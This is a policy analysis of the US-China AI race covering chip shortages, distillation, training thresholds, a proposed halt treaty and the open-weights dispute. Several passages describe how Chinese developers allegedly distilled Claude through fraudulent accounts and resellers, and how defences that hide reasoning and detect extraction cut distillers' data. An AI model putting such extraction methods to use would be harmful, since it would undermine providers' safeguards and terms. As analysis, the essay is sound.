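Huawei could compensate for slower chips by making more of them, but it is short of memory. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest. China's plentiful electricity doesn't solve this problem because, as Qian points out, cheap power helps to run inefficient chips but cannot replace missing chips and memory.

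The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be critical because it will show whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks moving to Chinese chips could later make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. He sees Chinese models trained entirely on Chinese chips as the real benchmark. Such models would also test the chokepoint much better than DeepSeek-V3 did.

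### The accusations of distillation

Chinese developers are said to take model outputs from the United States as well as chips. To distil a model like Anthropic's Claude, a developer sends it huge numbers of questions or tasks, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar text. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, stresses that nobody can steal a whole model this way. Distillation supplies training data, but the developer still needs chips, methods and the rest of the training process. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller ones. The American companies object to rivals distilling their models, which their terms of service forbid.

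In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* reports that Anthropic cited about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. MiniMax was responsible for roughly 13 million of the exchanges and focused on multi-step programming tasks, according to ChinaTalk. OpenAI and Google published their own accusations at around the same time. By September Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies over five months, and Alibaba sent most of them, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

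In July the White House accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 with data it had distilled from American models. It also said Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, as Chris McGuire recounts in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Moonshot denied the distillation charge and told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. Several AI researchers questioned whether the accusation was technically plausible, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026).

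Outsiders can't check most of these claims. Anthropic decides which accounts look suspicious and whom to blame, and it wants Congress to outlaw large-scale distillation. Ordinary use and distillation also overlap. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which resellers give Chinese customers access to Claude, and some resellers then sell the customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data.

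The practice almost certainly exists, however. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) draws on Chinese academic and industry papers that describe how to do it. In November a source told Reuters that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because it could no longer get enough data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's. If that is true, Moonshot relies on distillation to some extent, but it doesn't follow that K3 owed its performance to distillation.

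### How much distillation contributes

The best public experiments come from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI lists the results on a mathematics competition (AIME) and on difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond):

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
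| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Distilling R1 takes only around 4 billion tokens of data, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax could have collected 100 billion from Claude. The amount of compute that distillation saves depends greatly on the skill. Matching a given score on one mathematics test took over a hundred times less pre-training compute, but on GPQA Diamond the saving was only several-fold. Broad ability is harder to transfer than skill at one kind of problem. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but does not close it.

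The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation shortens the American lead over Chinese companies by about 6.5 months, ChinaTalk reports. By the institute's reasoning, the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad, and this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Recovering 6.5 of those months through distillation is equivalent to giving the Chinese companies four times as many chips. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

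Toner, however, told the Senate that public information does not show how much distillation matters, and that it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that data from frontier models gives a new reasoning model a very good start but does not drive most Chinese progress. Models also learn to reason through reinforcement learning on their own attempts, and a developer has to do that training itself.

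The defences that American companies introduced in 2026 should provide better evidence of how much distillation matters. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect extraction. Anthropic says early evidence suggests a 90 to 99% fall in the data distillers collect, though it expects them to find ways around the new measures. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If distillation matters as much as the Institute for Progress thinks, Chinese releases should soon fall further behind. The delay to GLM-5.5 fits that prediction, but a single late model is weak evidence.

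Programming may be an exception, because when a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can see each action even if the reasoning is hidden. A Chinese developer can train on those actions, check the resulting code by running it, and continue with its own reinforcement learning. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that once one Chinese company has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil from that company's model.

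### Testing the waiting-time formula

The 16-fold gap allows a rough test of the formula for how long an outsider waits, t = ln G / ln g, where G is the gap and g is the yearly rate of catch-up progress. The formula predicts a lag of 14 months if catch-up progress is 10-fold a year and 11 months if it is 20-fold. The best Chinese models trail by about six and a half months. Catch-up progress would have to be about 170-fold a year to match that lag, far above even MIRI's weighted mean of 57-fold.

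Much of this discrepancy comes from holding the follower's compute fixed, although Chinese developers keep getting more chips. Multiplying g by the yearly growth in their training compute corrects for this, much as the earlier adjustment did for cheaper hardware. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall gap between Chinese and American companies has not changed much, so the 4.1-fold growth for notable models is a reasonable first value. Using it shortens the predicted lag to nine months at 10-fold progress and seven and a half months at 20-fold.

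The size of the gap is uncertain too. 80,000 Hours gives 16 as the ratio between the two countries, whereas ChinaTalk applies it to their leading companies. Epoch AI's count of AI compute by location gives a ratio of about seven. Neither ratio measures training compute. American companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and they have far more customers: ChatGPT has over twice as many users each week as ByteDance's chatbot has in a month. National totals also include chips that no AI developer uses. The gap between individual training runs may therefore be less than sixteenfold, as it is in the uncertain estimate of a tenfold gap between R1 and o1.

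| Compute gap and follower's compute | Lag if g = 10 | Lag if g = 20 | g needed for a lag of 6.5 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-fold, fixed | 14.4 months | 11.1 months | 170 |
| 16-fold, growing 4.1-fold a year | 9.0 months | 7.6 months | 41 |
| 10-fold, growing 4.1-fold a year | 7.4 months | 6.3 months | 17 |
| 7-fold, growing 4.1-fold a year | 6.4 months | 5.4 months | 9 |

The true lag may also be longer than six and a half months. ChinaTalk adds about two months because American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, and open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones. With a lag of eight and a half months and a 16-fold gap, the required rate is only 12-fold a year, which is close to most recent estimates of catch-up progress.

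The formula is consistent with the test result, but mainly because its inputs are uncertain enough to fit almost any result. The test does affect the argument about distillation. A 13-month lead from a 16-fold gap implies that algorithmic progress and compute growth combine to about 13-fold a year. That is roughly the product of 4.1-fold compute growth and the old estimate of threefold algorithmic progress. If algorithmic progress is instead 10-fold a year, the expected lead is nine months, which leaves two and a half months to be explained by distillation instead of six and a half.

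Both calculations could be right, however. Estimates of 10-fold progress come from released models, some of which learned from stronger ones. Methods and data may improve threefold a year without any copying, with copying accounting for much of the rest. To settle this, researchers would need to know how fast followers improve without a leader to learn from. A government considering a halt would also want to know this.

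As scaling01 points out, the measured lag is backward-looking. A figure from late 2026 mostly reflects conditions before the new defences and the rental rule, so it is a poor guide to how long Chinese developers would need under both.

### If the leaders stopped

The same formula shows roughly how much a follower's dependence would matter after a halt. The scenarios below use illustrative values. They start from a 16-fold gap and assume 3-fold progress for a follower that loses the leaders' outputs and methods, and fixed compute for one that can't get more chips.

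| What the follower loses | Time to match the leaders' last models |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 9 months |
| The leaders' outputs and methods | 13 months |
| Any growth in compute | 14 months |
| Both | 30 months |

Losing access to either chips or distillation delays the follower by only four or five months, but losing both delays it by almost two years. Anthropic claims that closing the chip loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a similar lead of 12 to 24 months. A halt on training wouldn't by itself cut off either one. The halting jurisdiction would also have to keep enforcing its chip controls and guard its existing models.

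Those who expect Chinese progress to slow can point to a long record of Chinese companies following American ones. American companies developed the Transformer, scaling laws and the first reasoning models, and others quickly copied them. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute. Cloutier and colleagues describe the same pattern in each era of open models, in which a frontier company makes an advance, others work out how it did so, and the gap closes. Followers also save money by waiting. ChinaTalk notes that training data and reinforcement learning environments often become much cheaper a few months after the leaders first buy them.

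A follower that caught up would lose these advantages and face the leaders' costs. Qian cites an estimate that the share of compute OpenAI and Anthropic use for post-training rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026. Distillation lets Chinese companies avoid using some of that compute, but only when there is already a model to distil. Some Chinese executives see the same limit. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* recounts that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly because distillation could narrow the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. On this view, a halt would slow Chinese developers most after they reached the frontier as it stood when the halt began, which is when the government that imposed it would most want them to slow down.

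The case for continued progress after a halt rests on what Chinese developers can already do. DeepSeek invented a more memory-efficient form of attention and a reinforcement learning method that others have adopted. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. American companies also copy published Chinese methods, so Chinese developers are already producing some of the progress they would need. Beyond the old frontier they would have no leader to imitate, but the United States advanced the frontier without one.

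A halt might help Chinese developers. According to Qian, 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian says abundant compute and frontier research help to attract such people. A country that stopped frontier training would lose some of that appeal. American customers currently buy the chips that Chinese companies can't, and if developers bought fewer during a halt, Nvidia would have more reason to press for sales to China. Both effects are speculative, but they would weaken the chip controls when a halt would depend most on those controls.

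ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down would shrink the US lead less than many people think. It considers limits on American developers' compute and longer delays before release, but not a complete stop. In both cases American companies keep improving, so their lead can last even if China slows only a little. If American companies stopped completely, their lead would shrink, and Chinese developers' dependence on them would determine only how fast.

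The evidence suggests that Chinese developers would slow down but keep advancing. They clearly gain from American outputs, methods and chips, but no estimate attributes all their progress to these. ByteDance could provide a rough comparison group within China. If it obeys its founder's ban and still keeps pace with companies that distil Claude, the benefit of distillation is probably small. The comparison would be imperfect because ByteDance is much larger than start-ups such as Moonshot and Z.ai and may be using more chips to make up for the missing data.

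## Proposals to slow the erosion and the objections to them

If outsiders slow down after a halt but keep advancing, a government that wants its protection to last must also slow the erosion. Proposals range from tighter controls on chips to a treaty restricting AI research worldwide. The evidence for them is policy analysis and expert judgement, which can show what a plan would require but not that it would work. No government has tried the more ambitious proposals.

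### Changes that governments could not reverse

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments that would take away governments' ability to restrain AI later, and rates each as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse. He puts continued algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model in the last group, but rates losing track of chips as only difficult to reverse. A government can in principle find and seize a hidden chip, but it can't make researchers forget a published method. The ratings are Barnett's own judgements rather than measurements.

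His definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes models that could cause catastrophic harm only after someone modified them, and models that could substantially help develop a harmful successor. A government that waited for a model to be dangerous in itself would therefore act too late.

Even an honest developer that deleted such a model could not prove to a rival state that no copy survived, because developers normally train a frontier model as many copies on different chips and save versions of it along the way. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of dangerous models, because containing them afterwards would mean monitoring even the small clusters that can run them.

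One proposal is for governments to act early, because nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return in advance. They could, for example, require new chips to report their location and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They could also keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that would probably refuse inspections. These measures would not stop AI development, but they would make a later halt easier to enforce.

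### Why a training threshold has to keep falling

A training threshold is a legal limit on how much compute a developer may use to train a model, either without permission or at all. Governments want to limit capability, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the threshold limits compute instead. As methods improve, a fixed limit on compute permits more capable models every year.

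According to Barnett, a government has to lower the threshold once developers can train a dangerous model below it, and eventually small clusters that nobody monitors will be enough to train one.

The table shows how far a government would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to keep ruling out the same capability. It uses both ends of the range that Barnett cites for catch-up progress and a rate in between.

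| Catch-up progress per year | Limit after one year | Limit after three years | Time until the limit is 10²² FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 10²³ | 10²¹ | 2.0 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 years |

The clusters that inspectors have to find shrink at the same rate. If a government can safely ignore clusters of up to sixteen H100s today, that limit falls to a single chip after two and a half years if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, or after about 14 months if it improves tenfold a year. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 10,000 chips is probably easy to find, but one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and think it would be wrong to try.

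This is why Barnett believes that a restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, the compute required falls about 1.8-fold in three months, which a cautious threshold could allow for, but 100-fold in two years. Limits on compute alone would probably not stop this progress, since researchers developed many past methods with modest hardware.

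Some plans would last much longer. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, for 20 years. Even if algorithmic efficiency only tripled each year, it would grow about 3.5 billion-fold over that time. To compensate, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10¹⁴, which a single H100 can perform in less than a second. Progress would surely run out before then, but lowering the threshold cannot keep a halt effective for decades if research continues freely.

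The EU has been under pressure to raise its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which covers more models as training runs grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶. This makes sense for a regulator that wants to focus on the few largest models. A jurisdiction trying to halt AI development wants to prevent models from reaching a fixed level of capability, so it would have to lower its threshold as algorithms became more efficient, even if the EU raised its own.

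A compute threshold that falls over time still covers only training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that rules for individual models become less effective as more progress comes from improvements outside the base model. For example, a limit on training doesn't stop someone from getting better results from a published model by giving it more inference compute.

### The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose

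Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that combines thresholds, chip tracking and research limits. The United States and China would lead it, and both would have to agree to major decisions. It would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Barnett co-wrote the draft, so his analysis is not independent support for it.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
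| Training a new model | Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Over 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training below those limits | Over 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Smaller training runs | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Connected or co-located AI chips | Over 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

The proposal sets the main limit slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP given for DeepSeek-V3, because its authors didn't expect models of that size to be dangerous with 2025 methods. For runs that need approval, the developer would have to show its code and data to inspectors. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree before training began, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list.

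The limits on chips and training are designed to work together. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster of this size could therefore exceed the lower training limit but could not practically reach the upper one. However, if training methods became ten times more efficient over a year, the same chips could then train a model as capable as one that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten weeks.

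An international technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The body could therefore respond to a sudden discovery, but either country could block the repeated cuts that continued progress would require.

The separate limit on further training is meant to cover models that developers have already published. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these were open-weight. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, but they think governments could prevent large modifications. Small clusters would make this difficult, since sixteen H100s could reach the 10²³ FLOP limit in about ten weeks.

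The limit on clusters also applies to memory, which would affect who could run the largest models. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 TB of memory, and Kimi K3 needs about 1.5 TB. The three servers that could hold K3 would therefore have to be in a monitored facility. But a model with 750 billion parameters in the same format needs about 0.4 TB, so its users could run it without declaring anything.

The treaty would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on distributed training that could escape monitoring, and on AI chips and how to make them. Officials would monitor or prohibit each project. States would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it didn't advance general capabilities.

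Besides the steady fall in training requirements, the paper gives another reason for these limits, which is that a single discovery can be worth years of ordinary progress. It cites an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to around two years' progress at the historical rate. Governments can plan for a steady trend but might get no warning of a jump like this.

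### Whether states could enforce it

A state could sign the agreement and then train a model in secret. Scher and colleagues reply that the state would need chips and people, and that intelligence agencies could look for both. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research, so governments could interview them and notice if many changed jobs at once. Whistleblowers might reveal what inspectors missed.

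The technology for checking what chips are doing is much less advanced, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the mechanisms most important to a treaty are the least mature. Circuits that securely count a chip's operations might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Software can already recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work.

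Scher and Thiergart agree that most verification methods need years of research, but they argue that physical access can often substitute for technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras. They could also limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, so that the chips could be used to answer users' questions but not efficiently used in a large training run. Under the proposed treaty, operators would have to switch off any chips that nobody could monitor well enough.

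This is a reasonable answer for known data centres in countries that admit inspectors. It is weaker for military sites, which Barnett thinks some states may refuse to open. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Scher and colleagues also rely heavily on arms-control precedents, but say these show only that such measures are possible, not that they would succeed. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas the proposed agreement would fail if anyone built even one superintelligence.

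The treaty's members would first use export controls and sanctions against countries that stayed outside it. If these failed, members could disrupt a dangerous project by other means, which Barnett says might include military force in extreme cases. The threat would have to be credible, and he accepts that leaders might be unwilling to carry it out. But he thinks leaders worried enough to stop their own developers would probably also stop those in other countries.

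### Scientific freedom and lost benefits

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea", but they propose it because they believe capabilities would keep rising if governments limited only compute. They hope the restrictions can be narrow enough to do very little damage outside AI, and cite earlier limits on dangerous research. In 1975, for example, biologists at the Asilomar conference agreed not to perform certain experiments with recombinant DNA.

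The restrictions would be hard to keep narrow. The agreement's definition of frontier methods includes choosing and generating training data, which experiments suggest has been a major source of efficiency gains. Much of this work looks like ordinary data processing. The legal basis for the restrictions in the United States is also uncertain. American law automatically restricts certain information about nuclear weapons, even if a private citizen produces it, and the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

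Restrictions on researchers would also matter much less if AI systems could do the research, which is one reason Barnett wants governments to halt AI development before anyone builds such systems.

Some people fear that a system for monitoring researchers and data centres would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues concede that officials could abuse it, but argue that the present course is riskier because it might give the handful of people controlling a superintelligence unrivalled power. They suggest limiting officials' powers and requiring transparency. How persuasive readers find this comparison depends on how likely they think superintelligence is.

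The plan would also give up some benefits of better AI, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They add that the United States would lose its technological lead and that industry and investors would bear large costs. Their main reply is that people could keep using existing models. The treaty would also allow exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars. These could include training above the main threshold if the treaty's technical body supervised it.

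Their case also depends on how likely the danger is. They write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, and argue that no government would accept such odds from any other technology. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million could agree with everything they say about thresholds and still find the treaty far too burdensome.

A 2025 paper on the treaty argues that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at the time, but that further progress could make it less so. Since then developers have published much stronger models, which could not be recalled under the treaty.

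### Slowing down within a lead

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes a plan that needs less of it. As Kumari reports in *AI slow down* (2026), Amodei wants companies to have enough time to improve their safeguards and let independent evaluators check them, but says this doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. His plan begins with evaluators inside AI companies, followed by coordination among companies in democracies and eventually worldwide.

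Amodei treats the American lead over China as the time available for slowing down. If the lead is L months and American progress slows to a fraction r of its normal speed while Chinese progress continues unchanged, the lead lasts L / (1 − r) months. The table uses ChinaTalk's estimates of the lead with and without the advantage Chinese developers get from following closely.

| American pace | Time until a 6.5-month lead is gone | Time until a 13-month lead is gone |
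| --- | --- | --- |
| Three quarters of normal speed | 26 months | 52 months |
| Half speed | 13 months | 26 months |
| Complete stop | 6.5 months | 13 months |

Doubling the lead doubles the time, which is why Amodei wants to make it "as large as possible". He calls on governments to keep advanced chips from China, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

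These measures fit the evidence on Chinese developers. The table may also be too pessimistic, because those developers would probably slow down too. ChinaTalk argues that this strengthens the case for American regulation even without an agreement with China. But a moderate slowdown does less for safety than a halt, and American companies would still advance the frontier and produce more methods and outputs for others to copy.

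By mid-September 2026, the US government had adopted only part of the programme. It kept controls on the most advanced chips, but NDTV reports that the government had held back from sanctioning Chinese companies found to have distilled American models on a large scale. One reason was fear that China would restrict exports of rare earths, which the United States needs for high-tech weapons. In November, the rule against renting chips brought US policy significantly closer to Amodei's position.

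Efforts to widen the lead could also make the last part of his plan harder, because worldwide coordination needs China's agreement. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* as calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. The draft treaty would instead give China equal authority, but the United States would lose its lead.

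The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal, Alberto reports. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

### Whether any lead would be enough

Qian doubts that a larger lead over China would make Washington willing to slow down. People she met there told her that stricter controls on China would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down, but none of them could say how large a lead would be enough. She concluded from the policies aimed at slowing China's progress that the implicit answer was always a larger one.

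In terms of the formula, her objection is that a government can use only the part of its lead that it is willing to lose to slow down. If it has a 6.5-month lead and insists on keeping six months, it can give up only two weeks of progress. If controls extend its lead to 13 months but it then wants to keep 12.5, it can still give up only two weeks, so the controls have gained it no time for slowing down.

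Qian attributes this mainly to anxiety about China. Tests consistently show Chinese models behind, but people in Washington also worry about China's engineers, electricity, data and success in selling AI products. She argues that they often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements or judge the whole country by a few examples. On data, for instance, only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so companies in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, material. Someone can use any remaining worry to argue against slowing down, however large the measured lead.

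Her evidence comes partly from conversations on one trip, so it can't show how a government would behave with a much larger lead. Public statements fit her account, though. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". On that view, the United States has no lead to spare. A government could partly answer Qian by committing in advance to slow down once its lead on specified tests reached a certain size, although it could later abandon the commitment.

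### The dispute over open weights

Amodei's lead concerns what rival developers can build and does little about people downloading open-weight models. Such downloads became a major dispute in July 2026, when Moonshot published Kimi K3. GZERO Media reports that the White House considered adding Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations subject to American trade restrictions. Listing them would effectively have cut off American access to their models without a licence.

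More than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, wrote to the administration to oppose restrictions. They argued that a ban would weaken competition and leave a few providers in control of critical technology, so that a failure at one could affect many users. Microsoft and Nvidia have a commercial interest in open models, which increase demand for cloud services and chips.

Supporters also argue that openness improves security. Anyone can examine and test a model they have downloaded, whereas the developer of a closed model decides how much outsiders can see. Jensen Huang has made this argument, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Publishing the weights allows only some of this scrutiny, since developers can still keep their training data and code secret.

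Anthropic was the only major AI company that declined to sign the letter. Amodei argued that the developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it or add safeguards after release. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, also argues that users can keep running an old version even after the developer finds a serious vulnerability. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it too has a commercial interest in the debate. Amodei has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models, which would base restrictions on what a model can do and not only on how its developer distributes it.

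The Entity List would have been a poor tool for containing a dangerous capability. It might stop American companies from building products on Chinese models, but people elsewhere could still download the files, and a criminal in the United States could ignore the ban. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. The chips used to train the next model are one such chokepoint. Reviews before release could also help, but an American review can't stop a foreign company that refuses to take part.

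The US government instead chose a voluntary system. An order Trump signed in June lets companies give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and the final order rules out mandatory licensing, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. On 4 August, officials told companies that the testing would not cover open-weight models, a decision The Straits Times describes as a setback for Amodei.

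Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the programme will at first cover only closed American models with leading cyber capabilities, but that open-weight models could face review later if their abilities jump. By then the weights of earlier versions would already be in circulation. Some officials have considered restricting open models, while the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, wants to support American ones and says that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

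Beijing may have more influence over the supply of open weights than Washington does, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest ones. In July President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open-source AI, which he presents as a fairer alternative to closed American models. Yet The Wire China (2026) suggests that limits on open-weight releases "may now be necessary" for China, though this is the publication's assessment and not an announced policy. Companies can also change course for their own reasons, as Alibaba did when it kept its larger Qwen 4 model closed.

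If Beijing limited releases, small outsiders would lose their best source of new models even without an American ban. But the Chinese state and its leading companies would keep their best models, so the limits would not help preserve an American lead.
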